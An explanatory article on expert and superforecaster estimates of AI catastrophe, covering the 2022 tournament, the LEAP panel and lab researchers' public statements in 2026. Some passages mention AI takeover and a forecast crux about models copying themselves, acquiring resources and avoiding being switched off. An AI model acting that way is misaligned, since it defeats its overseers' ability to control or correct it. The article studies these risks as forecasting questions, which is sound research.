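An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had opinions about the risks and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That's reasonable, but the two groups' estimates differ only eightfold, so even a much weaker effect could erase the difference if experts were more susceptible to it. If the odds format cut superforecasters' answers by a factor of 10 and experts' by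 a factor of 100, their estimates of 0.38% and 3% would become 0.038% and 0.03%.

The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates that could have served as anchors, four of them exactly 5%. One reader suspected that the experts had stayed close to 5% while superforecasters felt freer to move away from it. A participant who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% suspected that people treated Toby Ord's 10% as the highest respectable estimate and didn't want to go above it. Either could be true of some participants, and the medians aren't enough to tell which effect was stronger.

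### Why months of argument changed so little

Some of the reasons are practical. McCluskey thought discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, yet the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months and covered 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few points that divided people, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Other participants complained of low effort. Some forecasters gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically inconsistent, and one estimated that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live.

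Participants also disagreed about how powerful AI would become. McCluskey found that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the latest round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who didn't see how an AI could ever understand cause and effect, and he pointed that person to Judea Pearl's work on the subject. In May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most didn't.

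Other sceptics doubted that even a very capable AI could kill everyone, because the logistics would be extremely hard and the AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. These arguments are much stronger against extinction than against disempowerment, which the tournament didn't ask about.

In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI, meaning AI that can replace human labour, had arrived by 2070:

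| Extinction estimate | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The top row differs from the main results because it covers only the people who answered this later survey. Assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070 raised both groups' estimates, but the experts' was still six times the superforecasters', so most of the disagreement wasn't about whether AGI would arrive by then. Extending the deadline by a century, to 2200, narrowed the gap more, leaving the experts' estimate little more than twice the superforecasters'.

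Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the participants may have failed to converge because people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. The failure would be more puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners.

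### The adversarial collaboration

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about extinction from AI and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project devoted to AI.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put it above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Because the organisers picked people for disagreeing, the gap between the two groups does not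 show how far apart typical superforecasters and AI experts are.

Participants debated on a forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. Sceptics also read essays making the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

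Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover in which billions of people survived in a functioning economy wouldn't count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
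|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Persuasion didn't account for most of the small change in the concerned group's estimates. Six members lowered theirs, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. The groups also remained far apart on a milder outcome, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32%, and the other group's was 1%.

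Rosenberg and colleagues take the result as moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem, since each side could list most of the other's best arguments. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed one important omission. The concerned group knew the sceptics' argument that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, but the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's views left out its argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission matters because that argument determines which side has the burden of proof.

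The participants' main task was to find cruxes, events that would change people's estimates, nearly all checkable by 2030. They started with about 250 ideas, spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33, and spent about an hour each on four. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and what the overall risk would be if it happened.

One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median sceptic thought this 1% likely and would have raised their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. The median concerned participant thought it 25% likely. On average, learning the answer would have narrowed the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant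 only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

A sceptic's current estimate limits how far they can expect to raise it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is a 20% chance that news by 2030 will raise their estimate to 1%. Since 20% of 1% is 0.2%, their estimate should already be at least that high.

For both groups, the most informative event by 2030 was people like themselves changing their minds. The concerned group's estimate would have dropped from 25% to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, halved their estimates. The same news would not have changed the median sceptic's estimate. For sceptics, the most informative event was the tournament's median superforecaster raising their estimate of extinction from AI to 5% or more, which would have raised the median sceptic's estimate to 1%. Two AI disasters with large and growing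 death tolls would have raised it further, to 1.3%, but they were less informative because the median sceptic thought them only about 0.2% likely. Faster American economic growth or compulsory testing of models would not have changed the estimate of the median member of either group.

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause a very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether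 AI is dangerous was therefore about how fast the world can change.

### How the short-range questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
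|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. They had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts in 2030.

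Language models improving faster than expected explains all four results, so it's fairer to treat them as one surprise, which the experts had thought two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. If the four questions had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have made this set of results about 65 times as probable as the superforecasters' did.

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them less accurate on some questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts' error was larger. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both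 groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found only near-zero correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of existential risk, so the record so far gives little reason to prefer either group's figures for 2100. Experts who correctly predict that AI will soon be good at mathematics could still be wrong about its effect on humanity. But some superforecasters gave low estimates partly because they thought AI progress was hype, which now looks much less plausible. Those who no longer think so ought to be closer to the 1% that the group gave when it assumed AGI, though still well below the experts.

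More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### The case for and against superforecasters

Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, and they have less reason than AI specialists to think AI the most important subject in the world. Forecasters did about as well as professional intelligence analysts, who like AI specialists had specialist knowledge, when both groups used prediction markets. Supporters of superforecasters often say they beat the analysts, but the comparison behind that claim wasn't quite fair, because researchers had combined the forecasters' answers with an algorithm while the analysts traded on a market with few participants.

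The tournament's results support this objection. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Combining people's answers therefore mattered far more for accuracy than choosing between superforecasters and experts. The long-range comparison does compare group medians, although the superforecasters' median comes from about three times as many people.

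A harder problem is that the superforecasters' record comes from short-range questions. In the project that established it, questions were open for an average of 214 days, and many concerned events such as elections, which have plenty of precedents, while advanced AI has none. One defender of the experts argued that technical knowledge therefore counts for more in AI than in geopolitics, where any newspaper reader has a passable understanding. The reply was that forecasting extinction from AI is partly a geopolitical problem, since it involves weapons, governments and a struggle that humans might win, and that training language models doesn't make anyone an authority on those.

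Selection affects both the experts and the superforecasters. People who already feared AI were more likely to join the tournament as experts, so a random sample of AI researchers might have given a lower median. But a gifted forecaster who became convinced that the risk was high might have left the superforecasters to work on AI safety. Other forecasters with good records gave higher estimates than the superforecasters. Hadshar lists forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, of about 4% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 1.9% for extinction, roughly two and five times the superforecasters' figures.

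Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted each other's forecasts, are another argument for the lower numbers. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top-scoring fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, far below the 3% for AI experts as a whole. However, that group of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters but no better at predicting experts, and they belong to a small community that has discussed forecasting for years.

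Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, helped run the tournament. In a 2025 paper, he, Karger and their colleagues point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. They see this as a sign that people reason less rigorously when nobody can check their conclusions. But someone surrounded by worried colleagues could easily overestimate other people's worry and still be right about AI. And on the AI questions that people have been able to check, the superforecasters were further from the truth. Tetlock and his co-authors acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in predicting rare or unprecedented events.

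## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and other forecasts since 2025

The 2022 tournament finished weeks before ChatGPT came out, so its figures don't reflect forecasters' views of the AI boom that followed. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to survey about once a month for at least three years. Because the members stay the same, the institute can see whether individuals change their minds. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests this may help separate real changes of opinion from noise, which one-off surveys can't do.

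### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts had completed at least one of the panel's first three surveys. These were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. The policy group includes staff at safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and at general think tanks such as Brookings.

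For comparison, the panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public members had been keen participants in the institute's earlier studies, and the team weights their answers to match the US population.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy on questions whose answers become known in time. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, almost three times as long as the median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

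To recruit industry members, the team listed about 20 frontier labs whose models scored highest on a public leaderboard or took the most computing power to train. It invited people the labs had credited as core contributors to recent models. It also invited randomly chosen technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, such as the self-driving taxi firm Waymo. Most of them build AI systems, so the industry group is narrower than Anthropic's poll, which covered staff from every department.

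Murphy and colleagues count frontier lab staff among the industry members, and their paper gives no separate forecasts for lab staff. They recorded whether each expert worked at a "top AI lab", but used this to adjust the overall results. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip maker.

The adjustment was necessary because people in industry were much less likely to take part. Only 57 of the 1,640 people on the industry list (3.5%) completed a survey, compared with 8% to 11% on the other three lists. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of the original invitees but only 8% of respondents. Weighting raised their share to 16%, so the answers of perhaps two dozen people count roughly double. This corrects for their low response rate, but not for any difference between their opinions and those of colleagues who didn't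 respond.

Some members also skip questions they have inside information about. Murphy and colleagues don't say who these members are, but lab staff are the most likely candidates, so the panel may lack the best-informed answers about unreleased models.

People with ties to effective altruism had the opposite effect on the sample, because they were 28% of respondents but only 14% of invitees. The definition was deliberately broad and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Reducing their weight made no meaningful difference to the results of the first three waves, which covered topics such as self-driving cars and electricity use, but it could matter much more for a question about catastrophe.

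### Industry members and other experts

Murphy and colleagues compared the four categories of expert in pairs on every forecast that clearly implied faster or slower AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed statistically significant differences, though chance alone would produce about 20. The team concluded that the groups did not differ systematically, which casts doubt on the common belief that AI company employees expect faster progress than everyone else.

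This is good evidence about the industry group as a whole. With 76 people in each of two groups, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between experts and the public over self-driving taxis. With only the 20 people from the five big companies, the chance would be less than half. If those 20 expected much faster progress than the other 56 industry members, the industry median might hardly show it.

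The result also concerns only the pace of AI progress, and two groups that expect the same progress by 2030 could still disagree completely about whether it would kill anyone.

### The risk wave

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was the panel's first survey devoted mainly to risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a major harm event by the end of 2050, meaning an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event occurred, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

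A severe enough power cut could meet this definition, so a 62% chance of a major harm event is compatible with almost any view about extinction risk.

The same wave included a question about catastrophe, defined as in the 2022 tournament. The panellists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause one, once on the assumption of slow AI progress up to 2030 and once on the assumption of rapid progress. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. These are the median expert's answers:

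| AI causes a catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 and by 2100, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. Optimists and pessimists both explained that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

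The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

In 2022 the AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and the superforecasters put it at about 2%, without assuming any particular rate of AI progress. The median LEAP expert therefore answers much like a 2022 superforecaster when imagining slow progress, and much like a 2022 AI expert when imagining rapid progress. This suggests some of the old disagreement was about what kind of AI to expect. That can't explain all of it, because a sizeable gap remained after the tournament when participants all assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

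The institute's summary gives these catastrophe figures for experts but not for superforecasters or the public, and it does not separate industry experts from academics. The panel therefore hasn't settled whether company researchers and academics differ about catastrophe, though it includes both groups and has asked them about it.

Short summaries of the panel's results can also mislead. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, the company that supplied the superforecasters, argued that the institute's post on Wave 5 exaggerated the superforecasters' confidence that AI would soon beat them at forecasting, and that the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute.

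*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MIT study that consulted 272 experts, reports much more alarming answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. That threshold is at least as demanding as LEAP's for a major harm event, yet the median LEAP expert's answers imply only about a 15% chance of a major harm event by 2031.

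If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one occurring. The risks overlap, since a single cyberattack could count under several headings, but the gap still looks too wide for overlap to explain fully. The format probably explains some of the rest, because people who consider 24 dangers one at a time may give each a noticeable probability without checking what their answers add up to.

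### A forecast about other forecasters

If moderate progress carries a risk between those of slow and rapid progress, the LEAP figures should give an overall estimate of catastrophe for 2100 of between 2% and 10%. Where it lies in that range depends on how likely the experts think each scenario is. The panel's first wave seemed to supply those probabilities. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

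Those numbers are forecasts of the percentage of LEAP panellists who will say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matches what happened, not probabilities of either outcome. The average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Readers pointed out the difference soon after publication, and the institute corrected its wording within a few weeks.

An expert's prediction of the panel's vote can differ greatly from their own probability. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 10% likely. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Their best prediction is then that 22.5% of the panel will choose "rapid" (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%), more than twice their own probability. An expert who thinks rapid progress is almost certain could likewise answer well below their own probability if they expect many colleagues to deny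 it.

The institute asked in this way because nobody can objectively mark a forecast of "rapid progress" as right or wrong, but the institute can count votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them. The drawback is that nobody knows how each panellist understood the question. At least one superforecaster later said he had given his own probability by mistake. Murphy and colleagues had already discarded a question about AI in school lessons because panellists had read it in opposite ways.

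The scenarios may also have influenced the answers. Even the slow one includes AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 had to choose "slow" as the nearest match, and might have inferred from the options that a reasonable person would expect at least that much progress.

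The correction does not affect the catastrophe figures, because the panellists gave them assuming that each scenario had come true. But the figures can no longer be combined in the obvious way, and multiplying the 10% by 23% would produce a number that no expert gave.

### When the panel expects advanced AI

The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

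The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they did agree by then, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a central date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that possibility moves the date when the expert's chance of AGI reaches 50% to the late 2050s. The question is again about other panellists' opinions, so a cautious panel might not recognise AGI until years after it had arrived. Unlike the first-wave question, this one asked for a probability.

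Other forecasters have since moved to much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", said in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of 10 November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the earliest forecast from its authors gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Its forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. Nextgov/FCW reported the same month that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

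These dates are two decades earlier than LEAP's, but the two forecasts also differ in what they predict and when they were made. An AI that can replace AI researchers might not be better than nearly all lawyers and accountants. The LEAP panel answered in the spring, half a year before the AI Futures Project revised its dates, and the panelists might answer differently now. The AI Futures Project is also a small team best known for a scenario in which AI takes off quickly, so its members are not a representative sample of the field.

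An earlier date for AGI would not by itself raise estimates of catastrophe by 2100 very much. The median LEAP expert already thinks AGI is 80% likely this century, so if AGI were equally dangerous whenever it came, being certain of it would raise the risk by at most a quarter. The speed of progress matters more, because the same experts think a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely if progress is rapid. A panellist convinced by the November forecasts should therefore give an estimate close to the 10% figure.

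Nine in ten Anthropic employees expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, which is much closer to the rapid scenario than to the slow one. They could agree with the median LEAP expert about the danger in both scenarios and still give a considerably higher overall estimate because they think the rapid scenario is more likely.

### Where experts and superforecasters have converged

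In the first three waves, in 2025, superforecasters' and experts' answers were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts about progress. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. Some gaps were large. For example, the median expert expected driverless vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%.

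By the spring of 2026 the two groups agreed closely on the broad questions:

| Forecast from Wave 8 or 9 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% | Not in the summary |
| Central date for that, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 | Not in the summary |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
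| US, UK or EU restricts the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | 50% | Not in the summary |

The best evidence that people changed their minds comes from a question the institute repeated. In the first wave, panellists predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered again nine months later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved because the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

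This differs from the result of the 2022 tournament, where months of argument had little effect. Watching AI improve may have persuaded superforecasters more than specialists could. The experts are different people, however, which weakens the comparison. The tournament's AI experts had volunteered to spend a summer on existential risk, while the LEAP team invited highly cited researchers and economists, whose estimates may never have been as far from the superforecasters'.

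None of these questions shows that the groups' estimates of catastrophic risk have converged. In 2022, the AI experts' estimate was almost six times the superforecasters'. Many sceptics in the tournament doubted that even very capable AI could kill most of humanity, and someone can hold that view while expecting AGI in 2047. Superforecasters who now give a major harm event a higher probability than experts have accepted that AI will cause serious accidents, but they may still think a death toll of 800 million extremely unlikely. Superforecasters are also more hopeful, with 70% expecting AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

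Hadshar recorded a forecast of about 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100 on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. That forecast is older than LEAP and so predates all of the 2026 revisions. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its users are a more mixed group than superforecasters. The site also can't give them a useful incentive on this question, because forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case anyone who ruled out extinction will look right.

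### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress during 2025, with help from the AI Futures Project. The newsletter AI Digest recruited the respondents, mostly through its subscribers and followers. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less.

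Half of the 421 respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, above 10%. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of published researchers, only 38% answered 10% or more to a similar question.

| Question | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
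| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

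The forecasters did well on the technical tests, where the forecasts of the tournament's superforecasters and experts had both been much too low. Their task was easier, since they were forecasting one year ahead instead of three. Their revenue forecast was far too low, even though they were probably among the strongest believers in rapid progress.

They also underestimated some of the dangerous abilities. AI did much better at hacking than they expected, and they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. These forecasts were too low, but they should have been too high if people who fear AI tended to exaggerate its dangerous abilities. However, they overestimated how alarmed the public would be.

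The review can't show whether respondents' estimates of extinction risk are accurate. Over one year, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The review also does not separate lab staff from other respondents, so it can't be used to compare them with academics and forecasters.

In Wave 8 of LEAP, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured just over three hours for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

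In 2025 the median expert had also given AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. In November 2026 one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI. This doesn't show that the 10% forecast was wrong, and a quarter of the experts had given 20% or more. Computer scientists, industry members, superforecasters and the public had all given similar answers, so the early proof is a reason to suspect that the whole panel was too cautious about AI progress, but not to trust one group over another.

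## Probabilities stated in public by lab leaders, lab researchers and academics

LEAP panelists all answer the same questions, and their individual answers are anonymous outside the project. Public estimates come from named people, usually in reply to an interviewer's loosely worded question, and others then repeat the number without the question. The table lists some of the best-known estimates, with the outcome and deadline each speaker gave and the post they held at the time.

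| Speaker and post at the time | When and where | Estimate | Outcome and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | October 2023, podcast | 10% to 25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for human civilisation; no deadline |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2025, Axios interview | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no deadline |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | March 2024, conference | 10% to 20% | AI ends humanity; no deadline |
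| Jan Leike, co-head of a safety team at OpenAI | 2023, interview | 10% to 90% | "Doom", undefined; no deadline |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | July 2025, podcast | "Non-zero", no figure | "Doom", undefined; no deadline |
| Evan Hubinger, head of Alignment Science at Anthropic | September 2026, post on X | ">10%" | AI kills all humans; within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, emeritus professor in Toronto, formerly at Google | December 2024, BBC radio | 10% to 20% | Extinction; within three decades |
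| Geoffrey Hinton, same post | September 2026, BBC | 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate" | Extinction |
| Yoshua Bengio, professor in Montreal | July 2023, Australian ABC | About 20% | AI turns out catastrophic; no deadline |
| Yann LeCun, professor in New York and chief AI scientist at Meta | Press reports, 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity; no deadline |

Amodei's 25% is the largest single figure here, but "really, really badly" could mean anything from a lasting dictatorship to extinction. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is probably the more pessimistic forecast, because it is for the worst possible outcome by a set deadline.

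Sources describe Hinton's well-documented estimate of 10% to 20% differently. Hinton is a Nobel laureate whose early work made modern AI possible. Axios gives the figure as the chance that AI causes human extinction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives it as the odds of an "AI-driven catastrophe" and connects it with Hinton's departure from Google in 2023. Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, add a time frame of three decades. In 2024 Hinton said that he personally put the risk above 50%, and that he usually gave a lower figure because other people thought the risk was smaller.

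Musk said in 2024 that he probably agreed with Hinton's figure, so their two entries in the table are closer to one opinion than two.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", but is not known for giving a percentage. Neither is Stuart Russell, at Berkeley, who has compared what the companies are doing to playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry must improve frontier models more slowly. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, record that Altman agreed, that Musk wrote "Dario is right", and that Hassabis approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. In their summary, none of these statements contains a probability.

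### The September 2026 episode

Coxon gave no probability either. In his resignation post of 8 September, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon judged his two former employers differently. He thought staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". This is some evidence that opinion varies between labs, though it is one man's impression.

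Hubinger replied within hours, in a post that VandeHei and Allen (2026) reproduce in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He wrote of his colleagues that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", but gave a probability only for himself: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". His estimate does not show what Anthropic's other researchers would answer. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

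Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, then wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Two months later, Mills's sources complained that executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks. That is hard to reconcile with Marks's claim unless the most worried senior staff rank just below the executives. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers of published researchers, but a paper's citations are a poor measure of rank inside a lab. A third safety researcher at Anthropic, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

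Support also came from outside the company. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Hinton telling the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction. Christiano, long known for expecting AI to improve fairly gradually, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This is a notable shift for him, although "meaningful" could mean 2% or 40%.

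Nolan called Hubinger's figure close to the 10% median for losing control of AI in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. But the survey question had no deadline and also covered disempowerment, so a respondent who answered 10% would match Hubinger only if they thought that nearly all of the risk fell before 2036 and was a risk of everyone dying. Hubinger is therefore considerably more worried than the typical researcher in that survey.

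Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, first responded with *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which treated the posts by Hubinger and Marks as more shocking than Coxon's because former employees had made such claims before. In a follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". If he's right, the question of what superintelligence would do to people if built hardly matters for the next decade. He and Hubinger disagree first of all about what the labs can build, as do many of the lab researchers and academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed.

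A commentary in Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon for giving few details. Hubinger gave few details too, as his post doesn't explain how he arrived at his number.

### Was it marketing?

Critics said that Anthropic and OpenAI were hyping their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them as incumbents. The timing made this easy to believe because, Nolan reports, Anthropic hoped to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own offering.

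The charge is weakest against Coxon. He told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the vesting date was only two months away. He could hardly profit from a higher share price. That defence doesn't apply to Hubinger and Marks, who still worked for the company.

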